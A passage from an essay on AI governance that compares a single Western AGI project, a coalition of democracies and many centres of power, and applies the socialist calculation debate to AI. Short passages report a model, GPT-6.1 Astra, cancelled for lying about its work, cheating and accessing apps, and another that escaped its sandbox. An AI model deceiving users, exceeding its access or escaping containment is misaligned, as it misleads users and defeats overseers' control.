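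So competition doesn't force every developer to release whatever it has. But OpenAI may not have given up much by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It turned to future models that it expected to be even more capable, and one of these, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). An assistant that lies about its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel the model. That makes this an easier test than a case where the two conflict.

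OpenAI's pause in August is a better test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave another reason, early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused even though Anthropic, its nearest competitor, had publicly insisted only days before that its own safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But OpenAI released Astra less than a month after the pause.

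OpenAI was clearly unhappy to pause alone. By 11 September Altman had talked to his staff about a joint voluntary pause, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that competitors might be hard to persuade. OpenAI later said that its pause had hurt it competitively, and argued that a developer who holds back alone can fall behind. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wants all developers to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed thresholds. The company has an interest in saying this, since shared rules would also slow its competitors. But its argument is fairly consistent with the race model, in which competing teams take some precautions and would take more if they could trust the others to do the same.

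A single project might not have handled GPT-6.1 better, even though it would have had no competitors. When OpenAI's plan for an October release fell through, reporters had reason to ask why, and the public learned that a leading model had become more deceptive. A secret government project would have no public launch date, so reporters would not have had that reason to ask.

### Merging the Western developers

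In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what would change if the West had one AGI project rather than several.

The most predictable benefit is less racing between domestic companies, but it might be modest. Teams inside one project can still compete, and governments could use regulation to reduce racing between separate companies. Some competition is also good for safety, because companies look for flaws in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible than their competitors, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. This last incentive applies to GPT-6.1, since customers can notice when an assistant claims to have done something it hasn't.

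A single US project could either intensify or ease the race with China. If the United States pooled all its AI chips, it would probably develop AGI faster. This might reduce racing, because a country with a bigger lead can pause for longer without being overtaken when AI passes human level, which is when pausing is most valuable. But China might pool its own chips in response, and might do so more effectively. A merged project would also be more bureaucratic and probably less inventive. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And leaders who create a project to beat China will find it hard to explain why it should pause just as it is winning.

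A single project could make model weights harder to steal because it would have fewer security systems to defend, government protection and a larger budget. It would also be a much more tempting target, so attacks might be more serious and come sooner, before the defences were ready. A very large project could even have more people to bribe and more buildings to break into than several small ones combined. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to help more against weak thieves than against China, which has the skill to get past strong defences and would want the weights more than ever. The government could instead protect several separate companies, or require them to meet a high security standard at their own expense.

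Hadshar and Davidson think it's "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it is "probably net bad", mostly because it would concentrate power. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others do. Someone like Yudkowsky, who thinks misalignment is by far the greatest danger, should give much less weight to concentrated power. But that alone wouldn't justify centralizing, because Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that it would make misalignment much less likely. To favour centralizing on their analysis, you would have to believe that it would allow more time for safety work, and that competition from China wouldn't take that time away.

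They also reject the idea, encouraged by Aschenbrenner's forecast, that a single project is inevitable. Training runs are getting more expensive, which favours fewer developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The military can work with AI companies through contracts, as it does with aircraft makers. The most likely route to a single project may be one company pulling far ahead of the others. To prevent this, regulators could require the leader to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

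Some argue that the quality of a project matters more than the number of projects. A merged project could give a few well-connected people a monopoly, or it could do only early training and safety tests, then give many companies access to its models. Separate companies could be free to race, or they could need a central body's permission before training much more capable models.

### The danger of sabotage

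*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a government's bid for AI dominance invites rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

China's leaders might fear that an American project would build superintelligence and keep control of it, which may let the United States dominate China, or lose control of it, which may threaten everyone. Neither outcome would be acceptable to them, so China has a strong reason to act before the project succeeds. It could begin by spying and then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could attack power stations with malware or, in the extreme, fire missiles at data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff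 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be a provocation, partly because rivals could see the site from space.

The main problem with this idea is that it requires rivals to know when to act. A better training algorithm running on existing chips gives no visible sign, unlike a nuclear test, which shakes the ground, or a missile silo, which shows up in satellite photographs. Even American companies have trouble judging each other's unreleased models. A state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and an intelligence explosion could be over before anyone had agreed on a response. States could also bury their data centres or spread the work over many sites.

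China would have much the same reason to stop Anthropic or OpenAI from building superintelligence on its own as it would to stop a government project. But an official project leaves rivals less doubt about the government's intentions, and a single huge site is easier to attack than ten ordinary ones. This weakens a crucial part of Aschenbrenner's case. He argues that a government project would create enough of a lead to be careful, but a project under attack may have to hurry.

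One response is to give other countries a share in the project, so that they lose less if it succeeds.

### A project run by a coalition of democracies

The Intelsat-style plan from Forethought is of this kind. The philosopher Will MacAskill worked out its details in January 2026.

MacAskill's project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. Taiwan matters even more to chip production, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Any country could join if it invested and followed the rules. MacAskill admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as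 perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from making all the decisions.

The United States would get 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that have agreed not to train frontier models, whether or not they join. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale in stages to new members, including companies, though companies could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

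These voting rules need more work. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, which is a two-thirds majority. Only the rule that six of the nine founders must agree would then protect its partners, and MacAskill's own draft treaty omits that rule. If every share counted towards the total, all nine founders together would have 67 percent, and losing one could leave the rest short of two-thirds.

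The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. It would concentrate on helpful abilities at first but eventually build superintelligence. Members would need permission to train any model using more than 10^27 computing operations, and inspectors would check that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research. Countries in good standing would get cheap access to some of the project's models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade.

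MacAskill accepts that the larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but he would "gladly trade" that for developers who can stop and start when they choose. The world would have less time to prepare before AGI but a better chance of slowing down afterwards, so the trade is worthwhile only if the project does stop when it should.

He compares the plan with three alternatives:

| Alternative | What a coalition project does better | What it does worse |
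| --- | --- | --- |
| A US-only government project | Limits the power of any one country, has more legitimacy, shares benefits more widely, and may have a bigger lead because members pool resources | More bureaucracy, and more people and places to secure |
| Private companies under regulation | More likely to have a monopoly, so less racing and more time for safety, with better security | More danger of concentrated power, and less innovation |
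| A global project under the United Nations | Easier to set up, fewer concessions to authoritarian states, no deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate, and less likely to include China, which could mean racing or conflict |

MacAskill tentatively concludes that an international project is the best feasible option. He worries that it would be a very unusual way to govern anything, that it might make slow or bad decisions, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. He doesn't plan to continue this line of research for now.

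Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single Western project, while MacAskill leans towards one that several countries control. Much of their disagreement is about whether partners could restrain the United States once the project had AGI. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks and balances at that point. Part of MacAskill's answer is to put half of the project's computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country kill switches for the data centres. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of them would have to agree to unlock the whole.

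These safeguards would be much better than written promises, but it isn't clear that they would work. Somebody has to unlock a model's weights to run it, and half of the machines would be on American soil, where American troops could keep everyone else away from the switches. The partners could also use the supply chain as leverage. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold the lithography machines that chipmakers need, and several countries together could threaten to build a rival project. MacAskill concedes that such threats are far outside current politics, though he thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. The partners would also have to win their safeguards early, while the United States still needs what they make, because a country that already has AGI and a large stock of chips has much less reason to fear an embargo.

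## The case for coalitions and many centres of power

MacAskill's international project would divide its votes among nine countries, but one organization would still build superintelligence. Other strategists want to keep many independent developers, governments and public bodies, which would form coalitions to work together on some matters and keep their own authority over the rest. Critch's pivotal process is one sketch of how such actors might end the danger. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar position by criticizing how people who worry about AI behaved.

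### How seeking power provokes resistance

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, prefer to hire people who share their worries, and try to keep some research and model weights private. Ngo, then at OpenAI, wasn't accusing them of selfishness, since nobody can get anything done without some power. But he thought they sought more of it than most advocacy groups do, because they judge actions by results, feel that time is short, and concentrate on elites who think alike. Many also believe that somebody needs a central plan because the rest of the world will act too late.

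Outsiders can't easily check anyone's motives. A person who wants control of AI to protect humanity will do many of the same things as a person who just wants control, so the public tends to ignore stated reasons and look at who ends up with more power. Ngo thinks this habit is useful because arguments are often excuses. He lists several kinds of backlash it has produced. Critics attacked companies for withholding models and billionaires for funding the field, journalists hinted at conspiracies, and AI ethicists asked whose values the AI would have. A movement also formed to speed up AI and keep it open-source.

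He expected the resistance to grow. In 2024 few people thought that control over AI was an important kind of power. Once more people did, he thought, those who are extremely good at winning power struggles would join in, and any strategy that requires the safety community to win would become harder.

Ngo therefore recommends work that outsiders can see as legitimate, such as informing the public and designing ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated. He also cares more about whether decision-makers are broadly competent than whether they already worry about AI, because he expects the evidence to persuade competent people as AI improves. In a later addition, he warned against feeling that it is your job to *ensure* a good outcome. People who feel this will want to control anybody who might spoil the plan, which will probably backfire and make them more worried and keener on control.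 Ngo would rather people made contributions that help if the wider world cooperates.

This is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's approach to pivotal acts, which requires a planner to explain how the danger would end. Ngo's advice is easier for any one person to follow. But if everyone follows it, there may be no one whose job is to check whether their combined contributions are enough.

Some later events fit Ngo's prediction. Ackerman's attack on the Anthropic-backed bill, for example, relied heavily on suspicion of the company. But Ngo's examples don't show how much of the backlash came from power-seeking. Many supporters of open-source AI had commercial or political reasons to oppose safety rules, and would probably have opposed them even if the safety community had been poor and obscure.

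One reader who looked back at the essay rated it at zero, arguing that Ngo and others had badly underestimated polarization. In the reader's view, Americans are so thoroughly divided into two camps that any prominent issue will become partisan unless the country changes its electoral system. Informing the public about AI could therefore make AI laws harder to pass. This is a good objection to part of Ngo's remedy, but it gives no reason to think grabbing power would work better.

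Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, worries about the harm a well-meaning movement can do once it has influence. He blames environmentalists for blocking nuclear power and so making climate change worse, although he asks his audience to take his more provocative claims at about 80 percent strength. He thinks AI safety advocates could make similar mistakes by blocking open-source models, which would slow research into how AI works, or by centralizing power over AI, which would create the conditions for an AI takeover.

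Environmentalism is an awkward example for advocates of many centres of power, because it shows that a distributed movement can also do a lot of damage. No central body ran the campaign against nuclear power, but local groups, courts and regulators could each delay a reactor, and together they stopped many.

### Efficient centres and robust networks

Ngo's more theoretical work on agents suggests how centralizing power could help an AI take over. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, such as a company, a state or a group of AIs. Ngo classifies agents by how much autonomy their parts have. The parts of a centralized agent carry out decisions from the top, while the parts of a distributed agent decide for themselves and coordinate through shared norms. A centralized agent is more efficient because its parts spend less effort bargaining or working against each other, but anyone who can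 deceive, impersonate or replace its leader gains control of the whole agent. A distributed agent is more robust, meaning it copes better with situations nobody predicted.

Theorists can define this kind of efficiency precisely. An agent that maximizes expected utility gives every outcome a number and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average, so its choices don't undermine one another. Robustness is harder to define because it concerns events that the agent's model of the world leaves out. Ngo calls his account of distributed agents tentative. His term "coalitional agency" refers to an ideal agent as efficient as a centralized one and as robust as a distributed one, which is for now more a research goal than a design.

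The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on decentralized AI, describes a small-scale working example from computer security in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. The example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which lets each component use only the memory and other resources it has explicit permission for. Someone who hacks one component can't automatically reach the rest. Engineers have proved this isolation mathematically, and systems built on seL4 withstood attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. seL4 is a success for decentralization, as the essay says, but every component depends on the core to enforce the permissions, so a robust distributed system may still need a small centre that everyone has good reason to trust.

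Wei Dai, who has long worked on how rational agents might cooperate, objected that Ngo's distinction does not fit well with an important case, in which many AIs have no leader but share exactly the same goals, perhaps because they are copies of one system. These AIs would have no reason to lie to or cheat each other, so they could coordinate easily and might outcompete everyone else. Dai argued that calling them centralized would be misleading because it would group them with human hierarchies, whose members follow orders but want different things.

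Ngo replied that agents can share goals without trusting each other. Citizens who all hate a dictator, for example, may fail to get rid of him because they can't act together. Dai answered that these citizens don't really share goals, since each would prefer somebody else to take the risk. Ngo agreed that the example was imperfect, but maintained that even agents with identical goals can fail to act together if they aren't sure their goals are identical.

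Suppose two AIs have the same goals, but each is only 90 percent sure of this. One has some computing power that the other could use 5 percent more effectively. If it keeps the computing power, the value is 1. If it hands it over, the expected value is 0.9 × 1.05, or 0.945, assuming an AI with different goals would waste it. So it keeps the computing power, and both AIs lose the benefit of sharing.

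Ngo thinks that people often solve such problems through procedural values like honesty, which they can share even when they want different things. He gives the example of honesty boxes in small towns, where customers take goods and leave money with nobody watching. Dai thinks ordinary game theory already explains this. For example, if the goods are worth £3 and a thief has a 1 percent chance of losing a reputation worth £1,000, stealing gains £3 but costs £10 on average. Dai accepts that people also use habits as shortcuts when they can't work out the best strategy, but doubts that this helps much in thinking about the future when the stakes are large. Ngo thinks groups train their members to have these habits, much as developers train an AI with rewards, rather than individuals working them out as shortcuts from their own interests. He thinks a theory that starts from each individual's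 ultimate goals leaves this out.

Dai's point about stakes seems the more important one for AI. In the honesty-box example, theft pays as soon as the goods are worth more than £10, and control of a superintelligence would be worth more than almost any reputation. Ngo's argument depends on procedural values that would survive that temptation. But Dai admits that after years of work, game theorists still can't really explain how advanced agents with different goals would coordinate well.

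AIs might have ways to build trust that people lack. Critch and others have studied programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. If the two AIs in the example could do this and became 99 percent sure they could trust each other, sharing would be the better choice. But then a world that ran on thousands of copies of one model could look distributed because each copy had a different owner, even though the copies acted almost as a single agent.

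Other readers doubted that a world of many powerful AIs could last. One argued that the first AI able to stop the others would do so, or would join with any equals to stop the rest. Another agreed that such a world would be unstable but thought the unstable period was still worth understanding, because that is when someone will probably write the rules for the stable period.

### What three programmes ask people to do

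Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants engineers and funders to speed up technologies that make defence easier, rather than those that make attack easier. They could build better air filtration and early detection for pandemics, and protect privacy with cryptography that lets people prove one fact about themselves without revealing anything else. He also likes Community Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. He prefers defences that don't need a central authority, partly because he fears what such an authority could do with enough surveillance.

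Defensive acceleration has the practical advantage that people can start without waiting for a treaty. But Buterin's experience of trying to keep Ethereum diverse made him worry that a balance among many AIs would be unstable. Although his programme aims to decentralize technology, in a January 2025 follow-up he described a centralized emergency brake for use if legal liability proved too weak. Large AI computers would run only if several international bodies signed a new approval every week. Each approval would cover all the machines or none, so the signatories couldn't favour one side.

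In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argues for spreading access to AI itself. He says people who protect websites and infrastructure need powerful models to find weaknesses in their own systems. He would also like developers to have their AIs check one another. He considers several competing companies much less risky than one, and thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the danger of monopoly further. In his view, users can switch between language models very easily, so a developer can't lock them in as the maker of an operating system can. This is a good answer to fears of an ordinary monopoly, but it doesn't help much if one company's AI gets so good at AI research that no competitor can catch up.

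Naam's essay *two ai futures to choose from* (2026) puts the burden of proof on people who want a singleton. He argues that fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power. This is a strong argument against giving one group permanent control, but a weaker one against a regulator who can block a dangerous release. History also can't include a catastrophe that left nobody to record it. One reader objected that diversity isn't always safe, asking people to imagine a world with a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

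Naam says he would change his mind if he really believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction, which Yudkowsky does believe. So they disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and someone could share Naam's hatred of dictatorship and still side with Yudkowsky.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, more than they argue that they should be. They therefore think society needs defences that still work when someone misuses a model, and they announced a nonprofit research organization, STABL, to study how to build this resilience. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* similarly argues that the backup plan for when a model's safeguards fail lies mostly outside the model, in the systems and infrastructure that it could damage.

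Kapoor and colleagues call their position the "missing quadrant" because they think many people who take AI's power seriously ignore the institutions that slow its effects, while many who understand those institutions want to keep them as they are. In medicine, AI might find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how regulators could speed up trials, for instance by doing more of the testing in computer simulations. They therefore ask researchers to measure AI's real effects, and regulators, professions and other institutions to reform themselves. The second request may be much harder to meet than Buterin's, because an engineer can build an air filter without persuading a government department to change how it works.

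The programme also takes time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and they still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. They see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and its abilities on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 fit this pattern, since a computer can check a proof. But the rejections apply only to the models tested, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly. If the agents start to pass, institutions may have less time to reform than the programme needs.

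### A gradual path

*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* (2026), which Nora Ammann wrote with substantial help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, combines many of these ideas into a story of how the whole transition could go well. Ammann fears that one actor, human or AI, could pull far enough ahead to impose its will on everyone. She is also seriously worried about a world in which nobody dominates and competition wears away everything that doesn't help people compete. In that world, people might hand control to AI systems through a series of steps that each seemed reasonable.

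Her way between these dangers goes roughly like this:

1. AI improves quickly but without one enormous jump, so for at least a handful of years no developer dominates the others.
2. AI makes it cheaper to reach agreements. It helps people find out what is true, work out what they want and negotiate, while secure hardware and tamper-evident sensors show whether others are keeping their promises.
3. Coalitions of people and AIs make many agreements that leave some members better off and none worse off.
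4. The coalitions spend part of the gains on protection, such as secure software and screening of DNA orders.
5. Attacking a coalition becomes expensive and joining it becomes attractive, even for AIs much more powerful than any person.

Ammann admits that easier bargaining doesn't make the results fair, because people who start with more will usually gain more. She thinks this may be acceptable if everyone gets richer fast enough. If Alice starts with 2 and Bob with 1, and both double their wealth every year, Bob is always just a year behind. But this depends on their wealth growing at the same rate. If Bob's grows by 80 percent a year instead, after ten years Alice has 2,048 and Bob has about 357. Even a constant one-year lag could be dangerous for Bob if Alice spends her wealth on weapons.

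The scenario depends most on the coalitions' defences staying ahead of potential attackers. If they fall behind, members will have to devote all their resources to survival, and a powerful AI will have less reason to keep its agreements. Ammann guesses that defence has the advantage over attack but treats this as an empirical question. If attack has the advantage, she says, there may not be much anyone can do. She also accepts that the plan would fail if one actor had a decisive strategic advantage.

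She gives several reasons why powerful AIs might cooperate anyway. The universe has so much unclaimed matter and energy that fighting over Earth could be a waste of effort. An AI that wants to build a more capable successor also faces its own alignment problem, so it might prefer to improve through better tools and cooperation. One reader replied that algae spread wherever they can, including into contested areas when there is open water elsewhere, and that AIs that copy themselves quickly might do the same.

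A more sympathetic reader suggested that defenders could win even where attacking takes fewer resources. If groups could prove to each other that a build-up was purely defensive, they could build as much protection as they needed without alarming anyone. But for weapons that nobody can defend against, this reader thought people might have to either agree not to build them or give a central authority the power to prevent it.

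### Safety and legitimacy

People who favour many centres often claim that a distributed world is both safer and more legitimate, meaning that the people affected have better reason to accept its decisions. These claims need different evidence. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* is mostly about safety. It argues that a single organization would be a single point of failure, would attract ruthless people to its top jobs, and would have fewer outsiders testing its AI for deception. It also argues that one centre could permanently impose its values on people who reject them, which is more about legitimacy. The essay lists dangers of having many centres too, including AI-enhanced biological weapons and repeated takeover attempts, and says that the two sets of risks are hard to compare.

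Naam argues mainly from safety, but he also cares about freedom. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up with family stories of how the government lied. Buterin argues from both, since he wants defences that protect people without giving anyone the power to rule them. Kapoor and colleagues argue from safety, and much of their programme would make sense even with a single developer, because that developer's model could still leak or fail. Ammann mostly argues that coalitions could be stable and safe. But she also objects to domination partly because someone would shape the future regardless of what everyone else wants, even if that ruler were kind and competent.

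Ngo treats legitimacy mainly as a means to success, because people resist what looks like a grab for power. That argument alone wouldn't apply to a group that hid its ambitions well enough. His theory of agents adds that a network is harder to capture than a leader, a safety argument that applies even to a group nobody suspects.

Evidence that one careless developer could kill everyone would defeat Naam's case for wide access by his own test. Such evidence wouldn't make an unelected group's rule legitimate, but many people would accept some loss of legitimacy to stay alive. Having many centres of power doesn't guarantee legitimacy either. Several AI companies already compete, and most of the people who will live with their decisions had no say in who runs them.

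## Whether one centre can gather the knowledge it needs

A central group with good intentions and wide support could still make bad decisions because it didn't know enough. Economists have argued about this problem for a century in the socialist calculation debate, which began when some socialists wanted the state to own every factory and plan what each one made.

### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that planners who abolished private ownership of factories and materials would have no rational way to decide how to use them. Suppose a factory can make pipes from steel or copper. In a market, its manager compares the prices of the two metals, which reflect what other buyers would pay for them. If the state owns all the metal, nobody buys or sells it, so these prices don't exist. The planners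 can count tonnes of steel and hours of labour, but they have no common unit for comparing them.

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. They could start with any list of prices and tell factory managers to treat them as market prices. The planners would then raise the price of any good that ran short and lower the price of any that piled up unsold.

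Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that somebody who knew everyone's preferences and all the available resources could work out the best plan by pure logic, but he denied that anyone could know all this. He granted that a body of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowledge of particular times and places. A shipper makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and somebody in a factory knows which machine is idle this week. Such facts change constantly, and statistics leave them out because statisticians have to group together things that differ in quality or location.

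Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should make the decisions that depend on these facts. That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, so people who use it buy less or switch to something else. Tens of thousands of people adjust, though hardly any of them know that the mine closed.

By the 1960s, Lange was proposing to solve the equations for the whole economy on an electronic computer, which he said would take less than a second. Martinelli quotes this proposal in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*. Lange described the market as "a computing device of the preelectronic age".

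AI could solve one problem Hayek saw with central planning, that planners would have too much data to process, and still leave two others unsolved. He also thought that people couldn't send some of their knowledge to a centre at all, and in later work he argued that some knowledge doesn't exist until people trade and experiment.

### Too much data to process

AI has weakened this objection the most. Human attention is severely limited. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second. The AI models it describes could take in hundreds of pages at once, or even a couple of thousand, and look up facts in far larger collections.

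A planner with plenty of computing power can do very well in a simulation. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, simulated an economy of 150 sectors and 140 firms and scored planning and market systems on eleven kinds of loss, such as unmet needs and inequality. The planner's average loss was about 0.10, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for a market with extra trading and hedging. However, only the planner could use a full table of what each industry needed from the others, and in a typical run about 41 percent of sectors had no firms. Fernández Salguero points out these flaws and doesn't claim that planning is better in reality. The simulation mostly confirms what Hayek granted, that a planner who has the data can calculate a good allocation.

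*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible economy and objective, whether some allocation of resources would achieve the objective. This rules out a universal planning algorithm, but real planners deal with only one economy and can settle for a good enough answer. Markets aren't guaranteed to find the best allocation either.

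Distance is harder for a centre to overcome than limits on computing power. A radio message takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and the reply takes just as long, so a rover there has to make some decisions by itself. On Earth the delays are tiny, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that they still matter in financial trading and combat.

Better computing also helps markets. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) predicts that AI agents will make markets work more smoothly by checking prices and shopping on people's behalf. The case for central planning therefore has to show that a planner with AI would beat markets full of people who also have AI, not just the markets of 1945.

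### Knowledge that people can't send

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and economists call such know-how tacit knowledge. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who meets a business owner about extending a loan and senses that something is wrong. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved in earlier meetings, but she couldn't list these cues for a planner.

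AI can sometimes learn a skill from examples without anyone explaining it. Polanyi thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, but cars now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute replies that driving mostly involves seeing things and moving in response, whereas a bank manager has to interpret human intentions. The difference is real, but people have often had to revise their claims about what AI can learn, so this distinction alone is a weak basis for deciding who should govern.

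A better argument is that an AI trained on records depends on the judgement of whoever chose what to record. A bank might keep the transcript of a loan interview and the outcome of the loan, but nothing about the handshake. More cameras and sensors would help, though local people would still need to say where to put them. The bank manager also learns by taking part, since she chooses her next question after seeing how the applicant answered the last one. An AI could conduct the interview instead, but it would then have to be in the room, acting on what it noticed there, much like Hayek's person on the spot.

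### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask who should own and control things once AI can turn local knowledge into data. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each party can put effort into the business, for example by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can cover all of this effort, so people work harder when they have more to fall back on if negotiations break down, as a manager who owns the ovens does because they could carry on alone.

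Suppose first that only the manager can hold the local knowledge. Headquarters gains nothing by owning the ovens, because in the model they are useless without that knowledge, and its ownership gives the manager less reason to work hard. The business therefore produces more value if managers own the ovens, which is Hayek's conclusion derived as a theorem about incentives.

Now suppose AI can record the knowledge and send it to headquarters. Two numbers then matter:

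- λ, which is at least 1, is how many times more productive a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that extra effort's value that a manager could achieve alone, compared with working with headquarters on one café.

The parties divide the proceeds by a standard rule that pays each one the average of what it adds to every possible team. Leaving out what is the same under both arrangements, a manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns everything and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers own their cafés. Central ownership is therefore certain to be better if

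λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as productive. Central ownership can also be the better choice below this threshold, because headquarters has more reason to invest when it owns more.

The model treats processing capacity separately. If there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can handle only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

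With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all of them. AI therefore helps the centre both by making local knowledge portable and by raising headquarters' capacity, *K*.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they see early signs of this in American retail. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies set when each shop baked and when it handed out free samples. The four biggest retailers' market share grew from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Most of this happened before modern AI, so it is better evidence about information technology in general than about AI. A bigger chain also doesn't necessarily give its branch managers less freedom.

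They expect exceptions. People may want a human judge even if an AI would decide just as well, and an AI may handle common cases well but fail on rare ones. Knowledge can also move from the centre to local managers, so a café manager with a good AI might have all the expertise of headquarters. They add that local decisions may have an advantage in times of turbulence and innovation, when quick reactions matter most. The arrival of advanced AI would presumably be such a time, so a case for central control in a settled AI economy may not apply to the transition.

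Moving from a café chain to a whole society is also a big step. Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that companies can plan internally because markets surround them. In the 1920s, General Motors built an elaborate system for sending local information to its head office. When sales fell in 1924, the company found that it had no reliable figures on how many of its cars people were buying, and had to set up dealer reports and hire an outside firm to supply registration data. A planner who owned the entire economy would have no outside market to consult.

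The objection that one centre cannot gather the knowledge it needs is strong against central planning of an economy, but weaker against a single AI project, which could still buy chips and electricity at market prices. However, there would be no market price for a month's delay in releasing a superintelligence.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek described competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. Cosmos Institute illustrates this with Sony's Walkman, launched in 1979. Sony's surveys suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and went ahead anyway. A planner with a perfect record of what consumers said they wanted would have cancelled the product.

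Even ordinary preferences may not exist until people face a choice. Davidson borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who asks what you would pay for a can of sparkling water. You probably can't say until you have walked five miles on a hot day and see one for sale.

Martinelli argues that central planning is impossible in principle, however good the AI, because a market depends on entrepreneurs who set themselves new goals, and neither an AI nor a government agency can replace them. Davidson similarly argues that AI can't be an entrepreneur because it learns only from the past. But in October 2026 an internal Claude model found the core algorithm of Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which an AI that could only look backwards would not have done. A computer can check a proof, though, while a planner whose AI had invented the Walkman would still have needed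 to sell some to learn whether it was worth making.

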